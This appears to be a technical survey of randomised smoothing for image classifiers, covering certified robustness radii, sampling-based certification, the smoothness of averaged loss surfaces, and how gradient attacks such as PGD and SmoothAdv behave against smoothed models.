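# The loss surface of randomised smoothing classifiers and gradient-based attacks on them

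## Smoothed classifiers, gradient attacks and the loss surface

Randomised smoothing makes an image classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the same neural network on all of them and returns the most common answer, whereas an ordinary classifier runs the network once on the original picture. A theorem then gives a distance for each picture, and no change smaller than that distance can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

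The guarantee matters because an attacker who can compute how an ordinary image classifier's error changes with each pixel can usually find an alteration, too small for a person to notice, that produces a wrong answer. The standard method treats the error as a surface over all possible images and moves uphill. Smoothing changes the shape of that surface and leaves the attacker with only a noisy measurement of its slope. A failed attack on a smoothed classifier may therefore mean that no harmful alteration exists nearby, or that one exists and the attack missed it. Most of the difficulty in this subject lies in telling these two cases apart.

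### Images, losses and distances

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The dimension d is 784 for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits; 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels square; and 150,528 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The scale is a convention, but every distance depends on it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a component that takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so they had to halve their radii before comparing them with other published results.

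The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p_y goes to zero.

Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises it by changing the image. "Loss surface" here therefore means the loss as a function of the input image, rather than as a function of the weights, which is the usual meaning in deep learning. On ImageNet, this surface has 150,528 input dimensions.

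The size of an alteration δ is usually its ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A norm of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image changes each value by about a third of one level. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, even though δ is small enough that the true class has not changed. Undefended networks are easy to fool at a norm of 0.5, where, as Carlini and colleagues note, modern classifiers often have close to zero accuracy.

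### How gradient attacks work

A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Even a white-box attacker usually doesn't know what noise a smoothed classifier will add. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the attacker sees the model and the clean image, but the defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation δ.

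The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from δ = 0 or a small random δ and repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + η · ∇L(x + δₜ) / ‖∇L(x + δₜ)‖₂ ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, η is the step length, and Π is the projection. Π shrinks the new δ to length ε if it exceeds that permitted norm, and clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1. Despite its name, the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step cover the same distance before projection, however steep the slope is. This limits the attack's reach, the farthest it can move an image. For example, twenty steps of length 0.05 cannot move an image farther than 1.0, even if ε is 3.

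Three other attacks are common in the literature. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest successful alteration to an image by minimising the alteration's norm plus a penalty that becomes zero once a wrong class has the highest logit. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box search, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

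### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Take any base classifier f, meaning the ordinary network that turns an image into a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

In this formula ε is the noise, though papers also use ε for the attacker's limit. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and it is the same for every pixel.

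This is a hard vote, in which each noisy copy contributes one label. In a soft average, each copy contributes all its softmax probabilities, and the class with the highest mean wins. The two can disagree. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 on 60% of the copies and 0.05 on the other 40%, with the rest going to "dog". Cat wins the hard vote by 60 to 40, but its average probability is only 0.33, so dog wins the soft average. A tiny change to the pixels almost never flips a copy's label, so the vote count gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Attackers mostly follow the gradient of the soft average instead, hoping to change the hard vote.

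Now let pA be the probability of the most likely class under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, and R comes to 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

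The proof works by looking for the worst case. Fix an alteration δ, and suppose that all one knows about f is that it answers A on 90% of the noisy copies of x. Among all base classifiers with that property, which one answers A least often on noisy copies of x + δ? An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics gives the answer: a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. With two classes, this worst case still answers A with probability

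Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, an alteration of norm 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the worst case is down to one half, and the vote can flip. Since that linear classifier is a possible f, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. But a real network is not that linear classifier, and its smoothed version may well keep its answer far beyond R. (Smoothness theorems offer a second route to the same radius, and one that covers soft averages too.)

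The formula does not contain the input dimension d. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet image has a norm of about σ√d, or 194, which is roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The guarantee therefore covers only changes that are tiny compared with the noise, and Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning them out. They also point out that larger images can take a higher σ before their content becomes unrecognisable, so in practice they can have a larger certified radius.

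Doubling σ doubles the radius R only if the votes stay just as lopsided, and heavier noise makes the base classifier err more often. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 67% accuracy on unaltered images. The best σ for a radius of 3.0 was 1.0, which reduced that accuracy to 44%.

### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so in practice prediction and certification both use n noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure for each.

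To predict, the procedure labels n noisy copies of the input, counts the labels, and tests whether the top class's lead over the second could be due to chance. If it could, the smoothed classifier abstains. With a permitted error rate α of 0.1% and 100 votes split between two classes, the winner needs about 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained 12% of the time at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions more easily than a change of class. An alteration slightly smaller than the true robust radius never changes the class that g would return, but it can bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain often. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if abstentions are counted the same way.

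To certify, the procedure first uses a small sample, typically 100 copies, to guess the winning class. It then draws a much larger fresh sample, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on pA, usually the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for a proportion. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it uses the bound as pA and one minus the bound as pB, which reduces the radius formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Setting pB this way is safe but can understate the radius. For example, if pA is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is split equally between two classes, the full formula gives 0.73 at σ = 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.64.

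Sampling also limits R. Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n). For α = 0.001, that caps the radius at about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. At σ = 0.5 with 10,000 copies, the cap is about 1.6. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested one smoothed ImageNet classifier with these settings and could certify 34.8% of images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0. Certified accuracy can therefore drop to zero purely because of the number of samples, which is no evidence for or against adversarial examples between 1.6 and 2.0.

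More samples help only slowly, and they take a lot of compute. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying a full set of 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Sample counts have not fallen much since 2019. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still report that a tight bound takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. This is why most ImageNet certificates come from a few hundred images.

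### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Several groups had tried classifying under noise as a heuristic defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, using differential privacy (a theory of how much one input can influence a randomised output), and trained the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness. Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved a still larger radius, which is the largest that can be proved from the class probabilities alone.

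The standard measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues reached 16% and Cohen and colleagues 49%. Better training of the base classifier raised this to 57%. Training matters a lot because a network that has seen only clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, which leaves no large majority vote to certify. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem without training anything, by putting a ready-made diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of a ready-made classifier and using the pair as the base classifier. They reached 71.1%, measured on 1,000 images.

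Progress since then has been modest and hard to measure. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 74% at the same radius and present it as a new state of the art. They fine-tune the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes, which they find with a PGD-like search over the noise. In their comparison, the recipe of Carlini and colleagues reached 62%, or 68% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the new method probably helps. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from roughly 65% to 82%, and 71.1% is well inside it.

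Other results from 2025 are lower. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, certified 64.0% of 500 images with a single network that handles the noise and classifies in one pass, which greatly reduces the computation needed for certification. Sun and colleagues certified 60.6% with a method that chooses σ separately for each image. When the two groups re-ran the 2022 recipe, Lei and colleagues got 61.0% with a smaller classifier, and Sun and colleagues got 64.4% at σ = 0.5. Results for this one defence thus vary by about ten percentage points depending on the classifier, the noise level and the images, so the current figure for radius 0.5 can't be given much more precisely than "a little over 70%".

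### Bounds from below and from above

That leaves more than a quarter of ImageNet images without a certificate at radius 0.5, and many more at larger radii. Those images may still have no adversarial examples within that distance, because a certificate is what Zargarbashi and colleagues call sound but not complete. It guarantees that the prediction is stable, but a prediction can also be stable without one.

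For a correctly classified image, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the norm of any successful adversarial perturbation is an upper bound. If the certified radius is 0.64 and an attack succeeds with a perturbation of norm 1.5, the nearest adversarial example is between 0.64 and 1.5 away. A failed attack doesn't change either bound. Attacks also give an upper bound on robust accuracy over a whole test set. When Cohen and colleagues ran DeepFool on an undefended network, its accuracy under attack was an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack could have fooled the network on more images.

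The lower bound holds only with high probability. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, puts the usual rate of wrong certificates below 0.1% and calls even that too high for security-critical uses. The upper bound holds only if the attack changes g's output. Confirming this requires running the vote at x + δ with enough samples to be sure of the new winner; fooling the base classifier on the clean image or a few noisy copies is not enough. An apparent success inside the certified radius is therefore more likely to be a sampling error or a bug than a real adversarial example.

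Attacks provide the only evidence between the two bounds, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, the gradients misdirect or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This can happen when the loss surface is so flat, jagged or noisy that the computed gradient no longer points towards higher loss. The attack's low success rate then makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

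## Theory: what averaging over noise does to the surface

Averaging over Gaussian noise removes the jaggedness from a network's loss surface. It can also leave large parts of the surface nearly flat, where gradient attacks can fail just as they can on a jagged surface. Theory sets exact limits on the steepness and curvature of a smoothed surface, and these limits explain why averaging can help an attacker in some places and hinder them in others.

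### The surface of an ordinary network

The base classifier in most smoothing experiments is a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. It alternates linear layers with the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For any image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is a linear map from pixels to logits, so the gradient of every logit is constant. When a change to the image switches one of them, the gradient jumps. The space of images therefore splits into a huge number of flat-sided cells, and the logits are linear inside each cell and have kinks at the walls. The softmax and the logarithm make the loss curved inside each cell, but they don't remove the kinks.

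Kinks do little harm to an attack if neighbouring cells have similar gradients. They do more harm when the surface is steep and its slope changes quickly. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) searched for the steepest slope within 0.15 of an image and found a local Lipschitz constant of about 235 for a 110-layer ResNet trained without noise. A vector of class probabilities can move by at most √2, so a slope of 235 must end within about 0.006. A typical PGD step of 0.05 is about eight times as long, so the gradient at the start of the step can be a poor guide to the loss at its end.

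Steepness also makes ordinary networks hard to certify. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule: if a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L, its answer cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's. Nearly every feed-forward network has such a constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. The cheap upper bound multiplies the constants of the separate layers. For the same ResNet, Delattre and colleagues put that product at 2.34 × 10¹⁰. A margin between two probabilities is at most 1, so the guaranteed radius would be at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

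Curvature is even harder to bound. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed curvature bounds for small networks with smooth activation functions. Those bounds do not hold for ReLU networks, which have no second derivative at a kink.

### Why averaging makes the probabilities smooth

Let f(x) be 1 if the base classifier answers A and 0 otherwise. (For a soft average, let f be the softmax probability of A instead; everything below holds for both.) The smoothed probability of A is the average of f over the noise, and one can write it as an integral over all images y:

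p(x) = ∫ f(y) · N(y − x) dy

where N is the density of the Gaussian noise. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. In this form, x appears only inside N, so taking the derivative of p means taking the derivative of the Gaussian and leaving f alone. The Gaussian has derivatives of every order. Hence p has them too, even if f jumps abruptly between 0 and 1.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any base classifier that outputs only labels. It also proves that p is analytic, meaning that its Taylor series around any point converges to p everywhere. A smoothed surface therefore has no perfectly level plateau unless p is constant everywhere. Someone who knew every derivative at a single image could in principle work out the exact distance to the boundary, but even the first derivative takes a lot of computation to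 measure.

That first derivative has a simple form:

∇p(x) = E[ ε · f(x + ε) ] / σ²

A noise vector ε contributes to the average only if the network labels its noisy copy A, so the average points towards the side where A gets more of its votes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that this identity, known as Stein's lemma, needs no gradient from the network and works for hard votes. The exact probability of A therefore has a gradient everywhere, even though the vote count in a fixed set of noisy copies has no useful gradient.

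Averaging over Gaussian noise shrinks fine detail much more than coarse detail. If f contains a sine wave with wavelength λ in some direction, convolution with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ multiplies the wave's amplitude by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). At σ = 0.5, a wave with wavelength 5 keeps 82% of its amplitude, one with wavelength 1 keeps 0.7%, and one with wavelength 0.5 keeps less than one part in 300 million. Structure much finer than σ, including the steep slopes that end within 0.006, is therefore almost entirely absent from the exact smoothed surface. The averaging makes the class probabilities smooth, but the smoothed classifier's label still jumps from one class to another at a boundary.

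### Limits on slope and curvature

To find the largest possible slope, write Z for ε/σ, which is standard normal noise, and pick a direction u of length 1. The slope of p in that direction is E[(Z·u) f]/σ. Now hold p fixed, so that f can equal 1 only on a set of noise vectors with total probability p. The slope is largest if that set contains the vectors with the largest Z·u. These are all the vectors beyond some flat boundary perpendicular to u, which is the same linear classifier that gave the worst case in the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. The calculation gives

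‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ ≤ 1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ

where φ is the standard normal density. No assumption about the network enters. A base classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 235, or with no finite one at all, has smoothed probabilities whose slope is at most 0.80 when σ = 0.5.

A similar argument bounds the curvature. The second derivative of p in direction u is E[((Z·u)² − 1) f]/σ². Its largest possible value is 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.48/σ², which occurs when f equals 1 where |Z·u| exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. Swapping these two values of f gives the lowest possible value, about −0.48/σ².

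This limits how much the gradient can change between an attacker's steps. At σ = 0.5, a step of length 0.05 changes it by at most about 0.10. The limit is the same however large the gradient is, so it guarantees a steady direction only where the surface is steep. Near the maximum slope of 0.80, the gradient's direction can barely turn in one step, but where the slope is 0.01, a change of 0.10 is enough to reverse it.

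Rescaling p to Φ⁻¹(p), which stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, gives a third limit. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is ‖∇p‖/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The first limit implies that this is at most 1/σ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier.

An alteration δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius from smoothness, whereas Cohen and colleagues derived it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Sun and colleagues rely on the same Lipschitz property but choose σ separately for each image. Their extension requires σ to stay constant throughout the ball they want to certify around the image.

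### A flat boundary worked through

Suppose that the base classifier answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other. Let an image lie on A's side at distance s from the boundary, and let t = s/σ. A noisy copy gets the answer A unless the noise carries it more than s towards the boundary, so p = Φ(t), and the slope of p is φ(t)/σ. For σ = 0.5 the numbers are:

| Distance s | t | p | Slope of p | Slope of cross-entropy, −log p | Slope of Φ⁻¹(p) |
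|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.9987 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.99997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 2 |

The surface is smooth everywhere, but its slope falls by a factor of 90 between the boundary and t = 3. Cross-entropy does not fix this flatness, because its slope is the slope of p divided by p, and p is close to 1 in the flat region. The logarithm steepens the loss only where p is small, on the far side of the boundary, where the attack has already succeeded.

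An attacker can choose a loss that is steep in the right place. Φ⁻¹(p) has a slope of 2 at every distance. The more familiar targeted loss −log(1 − p), which the attacker lowers to make B more likely, has a slope of about 6.6 at t = 3. But all of these losses depend only on p, so at any image their gradients lie along the same line. They differ only in length, which PGD divides out. With exact gradients and a flat boundary, normalised PGD would move straight from t = 4 to the boundary whichever loss it used.

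Flatness therefore hinders an attack only when something else disturbs the gradient. A disturbance too small to matter where the slope is 0.80 can outweigh a slope of 0.0003. On a real surface, that disturbance can come from curvature or from the attacker's use of a finite number of noisy copies to estimate the gradient.

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues prove that a smoothed probability with σ = 1 has a slope of at most √(2/π), about 0.80. This bound is valid but twice as large as it needs to be. At the same σ, the flat boundary has a slope of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the argument above shows that nothing can be steeper. (The true maximum at σ = 0.5 is also about 0.80, so the two are easy to confuse.) The proof adds up |Z·u| over noise on both sides of the image, but only one side can increase the slope because f is never negative.

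The slip has one small consequence, which is that it makes one of their remarks wrong. They say that this simple bound and the bound on Φ⁻¹(p) give the same guarantee when the top two classes are nearly tied. With their constant, the simple bound gives only half the radius that the other bound gives in a two-class near-tie. Halving the constant makes the remark correct. The slip doesn't affect their derivation of the certificate, which uses only the bound on Φ⁻¹(p).

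### Level ground close to a boundary

A small slope means that the boundary is far away in the flat-boundary example, but not in general. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied how much larger the certified radius becomes if one knows the gradient as well as p. In their worst case, the image lies in a slab of class A between two parallel boundaries, with the other class on both sides. If the image is exactly in the middle, the two sides' contributions to the gradient cancel and the gradient is zero.

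When p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the ordinary certificate is 0.64. If the gradient is zero, the result of Levine and colleagues raises it to 0.82, and in the sandwich example the smoothed classifier's prediction does change at that distance. An attack that starts exactly at the image has no direction to follow, even though an adversarial example lies 0.82 away. A small random offset to the starting point would be enough to give it one.

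At the other extreme, if the slope equals the maximum φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, the base classifier must be linear and the boundary lies exactly at the certified radius. A steep slope is therefore good evidence that the boundary is close, but a shallow slope is only weak evidence that it is far. Levine and colleagues call their result negative, which seems right, because their certificates are the largest that p and the size of the gradient allow, and the gain is small even ignoring the computation needed to estimate the gradient.

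### What the certificate leaves out

Brau and colleagues explain how a certificate can underestimate the true distance to a decision boundary. That distance is a function of the image, and its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere. A score with a slope of at most 1 can serve as a lower bound on the distance, but where its slope is less than 1, it grows more slowly than the distance and underestimates it. For a two-class smoothed classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p) is such a score. It equals the true distance when the boundary is flat and usually underestimates it when the boundary curves.

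The underestimate can be very large for images of ImageNet size. Suppose that the base classifier answers A inside a ball centred on the image and B everywhere outside, with the radius of the ball chosen so that p = 0.9 at σ = 0.5. The certificate is 0.64, as before. To find the true distance, note that ‖Z‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), and that moving the image by δ adds ‖δ‖²/σ² to the mean. Bringing A's share down from 90% to one half takes a shift of about 1.28 standard deviations, so

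‖δ‖ ≈ σ · (1.28 · √(2d))^(1/2)

For d = 150,528 this is about 13, roughly twenty times the certified radius. The gradient at the centre is zero, as it was in the sandwich, where the boundary was 0.82 away, so neither p nor the gradient distinguishes the two cases. The decision regions of real networks aren't perfect balls, but the example shows how far beyond the certified radius the nearest adversarial example can be.

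*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studies this blind spot for cone-shaped boundaries and boundaries made of two flat pieces, with the image at the tip or the fold. The sharper the boundary, the more the standard method underestimates the vote that survives an attack. For the sharpest boundaries, the shortfall approaches 100 percentage points as the dimension grows, and in that limit the standard method guarantees nothing even though the classification problem is trivial.

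The theorem assumes noise drawn uniformly from a ball, and its most extreme case doesn't apply to Gaussian noise. With uniform noise, a unanimous vote leaves everything outside the ball unknown. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so a p of exactly 1 would give an infinite certified radius. The broader point still holds for Gaussian noise, because both kinds of certificate depend only on the share of votes, not on the shape of the region that produced it.

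Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks. With uniform noise, a standard certificate can be optimal only if the winning class loses votes as the noise gets wider. When they widened the noise ball by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 models, the winning class gained votes on nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificates for those images were too small. They did not measure how much too small. In theory, testing the base classifier with many different noise distributions brings the certificate as close as one likes to the true value. In the general proof, however, the number of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method is infeasible for photographs.

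Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to another simplification. The worst-case linear classifier jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary, but a soft network with Lipschitz constant L needs a ramp at least 1/L wide. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p) then has a smaller local Lipschitz constant than 1/σ, which gives a larger radius. For the values in their illustration, L = 4 and σ = 0.12, their formula limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) at p = 0.5 to about 7.0, compared with the standard limit of 8.3. The benefit shrinks quickly as the noise grows. With L = 4 and σ = 0.5, the limit falls by only about 1%, because the noise is already much wider than the ramp.

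The theorem is sound, but the experimental evidence that it helps explain the gap is weaker. Delattre and colleagues estimated L by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point, so the larger radii are approximations rather than certificates. They compared these radii with accuracy under a PGD attack that did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and they acknowledge that this probably made the measured robustness too high. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weak attack.

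### When a system discards noisy copies

All these limits are for a vote that counts every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies that look unrealistic, or on which the network is unsure, and take the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the resulting vote shares into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. The filtered vote share for class A is the probability that a copy is kept and labelled A, divided by the probability that it is kept. Both probabilities are smooth and obey the limits, but their ratio can be much steeper than either.

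In their one-dimensional example, σ = 1 and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, all labelled 0, or above 1, all labelled 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the boundary is at zero, only 0.1 away. At the boundary, Φ⁻¹ of the filtered share has a slope of 1.9, compared with at most 1 for an unfiltered smoothed classifier. Widening the gap between the two retained regions makes the slope steeper. Khilji and colleagues prove that, if the filter is unknown, even a 99% share of the retained votes guarantees no positive radius.

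They also prove that the usual formula holds if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For any other fixed filter, one can apply the formula to the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and labelled A, which counts discarded copies as votes against A. In the example this gives exactly 0.1. A third method can certify larger radii for some non-convex filters, but it requires a proven bound on how widely the retained noise spreads. Clipping or repairing noisy copies before classification leaves the usual formula valid, because each copy still counts as one vote.

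The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Khilji and colleagues found verified label changes inside the radii that the usual formula gave for a publicly released confidence filter. An attack that succeeds inside a published radius may therefore mean that the certificate is wrong, and a good first check is whether the system discards any noisy copies of the input.

### Training on noise and averaging over noise

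Most smoothed classifiers use a base classifier trained on noisy images, so comparing one with an ordinary network mixes the effects of averaging and of training on noise. Averaging imposes the limits above on any network, however it was trained, while training on noise changes the base classifier before any averaging.

The Lipschitz estimates of Delattre and colleagues isolate the effect of training with noise, because they describe single passes through the base classifier, without averaging. Their 110-layer ResNet had a local Lipschitz constant of 235 after training without noise, 27 after training with σ = 0.12, 19 with σ = 0.5 and 3.8 with σ = 1.0. Training with noise therefore gives an attacker a much gentler surface even when the attack targets the base classifier alone. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stayed between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ throughout, so that bound is a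 poor guide to the surface near an image.

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, separated the effects of training on noise and smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. Smoothing a network that had not been trained on noise made its accuracy collapse at lower noise levels than for a noise-trained network, roughly where smoothing began to provide useful robustness. Noise-trained networks without smoothing were about as robust under attack as smoothed ones, especially at small noise levels. However, the unsmoothed networks faced ordinary PGD, while the smoothed ones faced a version adapted to smoothing. If the adapted attack was weaker, the comparison overstates the smoothed networks' robustness. Still, the result is a reason not to credit averaging with all of a smoothed classifier's robustness.

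### Two predictions about attacks

The theory supports two opposite predictions. The first is that smoothing helps the attacker. It removes the fine structure that makes an ordinary network's gradient unreliable over the length of a step, and where the surface is steep, it guarantees that the gradient changes direction slowly. Small bumps in the loss, where an attack could get stuck, disappear if they are much narrower than σ. An attack that fails on the base classifier because of jagged gradients might succeed on the smoothed one if it can compute the smoothed gradient accurately.

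More noise can make a distant boundary easier to detect. For a flat boundary at distance 1.5 from the image, the slope of p at the image is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with σ = 0.25, 0.009 with σ = 0.5 and 0.13 with σ = 1.0. At distance s, the slope is φ(s/σ)/σ, which is greatest when σ = s, so more noise flattens the surface at the image only once σ exceeds s.

The second prediction is that smoothing hinders the attacker, because it moves the decision boundary away from the image and flattens the loss surface around it. An ordinary network's adversarial examples often lie in thin regions of the wrong class close to the image. Too few noisy copies fall in such a region to change the majority vote, so the attacker has to reach a larger one. If the nearest larger region is several σ away, the gradient at the image is tiny, and an attack that cannot move far enough will fail even with perfect gradients.

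This second prediction depends on the shape of the boundary. Averaging does not move a flat boundary. It removes thin regions of the right class as readily as thin regions of the wrong one, so it can also bring a boundary closer to the image. In the ball example, the base classifier's boundary is about 194 from the image and the smoothed classifier's is about 13.

Both effects can occur in the same experiment, and the choice of attack size affects which one is visible. At a fixed size, attacks succeed less often if the boundary has moved outwards. Scaling the size in proportion to the boundary's distance removes that effect, so the effect of steadier gradients may become visible. Raising σ without retraining the base classifier changes only the averaging, while raising it in training as well also changes the network, so the two experiments may give different results.

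## Theory: the gradient an attacker can compute

The limits on slope and curvature apply to the exact smoothed surface, which averages over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. An attacker can only run the network on n copies and follow an estimate of the gradient. The estimate's accuracy depends on n, on the image's distance from the boundary, and on how the attacker computes a gradient from the vote. For the same ImageNet image, one method may find the right direction with a few dozen copies while another needs hundreds of thousands.

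### Why a vote count has no slope

Suppose the attacker draws n noise vectors and keeps them. The estimated probability of class A is its share of the votes:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(x + εᵢ) = A}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As the image moves, this share stays constant until one of the n copies crosses a boundary of the base classifier, and then it jumps by 1/n. The estimated surface therefore consists of level plateaus separated by small cliffs. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients by working backwards through a network's layers, gives a gradient of zero on every plateau. Levine and colleagues rule it out for hard votes for this reason.

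The flat-boundary example shows how wide the plateaus can be. With σ = 0.5, an image at t = 3 lies 1.5 from the boundary, and each noisy copy votes for A with probability 0.99865. All n copies vote for A with probability 0.99865ⁿ, which is about 87% for n = 100 and 44% for n = 600, and a unanimous vote contains no information about direction. Even an attacker who guessed the direction correctly would usually see no effect, because a full step of 0.05 straight towards the boundary changes, on average, 0.05 votes out of 100 or 0.3 out of 600.

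Attackers get around this either by replacing the vote with something that has a slope, or by estimating the slope without differentiating the network.

### Backpropagation through a soft average

Let F(x) be the softmax probability that the base classifier gives the correct class. SmoothAdv, the attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers, uses F in place of the vote and climbs the loss −log E[F(x + ε)]. With n copies, the gradient of that loss is approximately

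−∇ log( (1/n) Σᵢ F(x + εᵢ) ) = − Σᵢ ∇F(x + εᵢ) / Σᵢ F(x + εᵢ)

The attacker runs the network on the n copies, averages the n probabilities, takes the logarithm and backpropagates to the pixels. Every copy is the same image plus a constant, so the copies' pixel gradients add up.

Salman and colleagues note that this estimate is biased for any finite n, but converges to the exact gradient as n grows if F is smooth. The bias does little harm because it comes entirely from dividing by an estimated average. This division changes only the gradient's length, which PGD discards.

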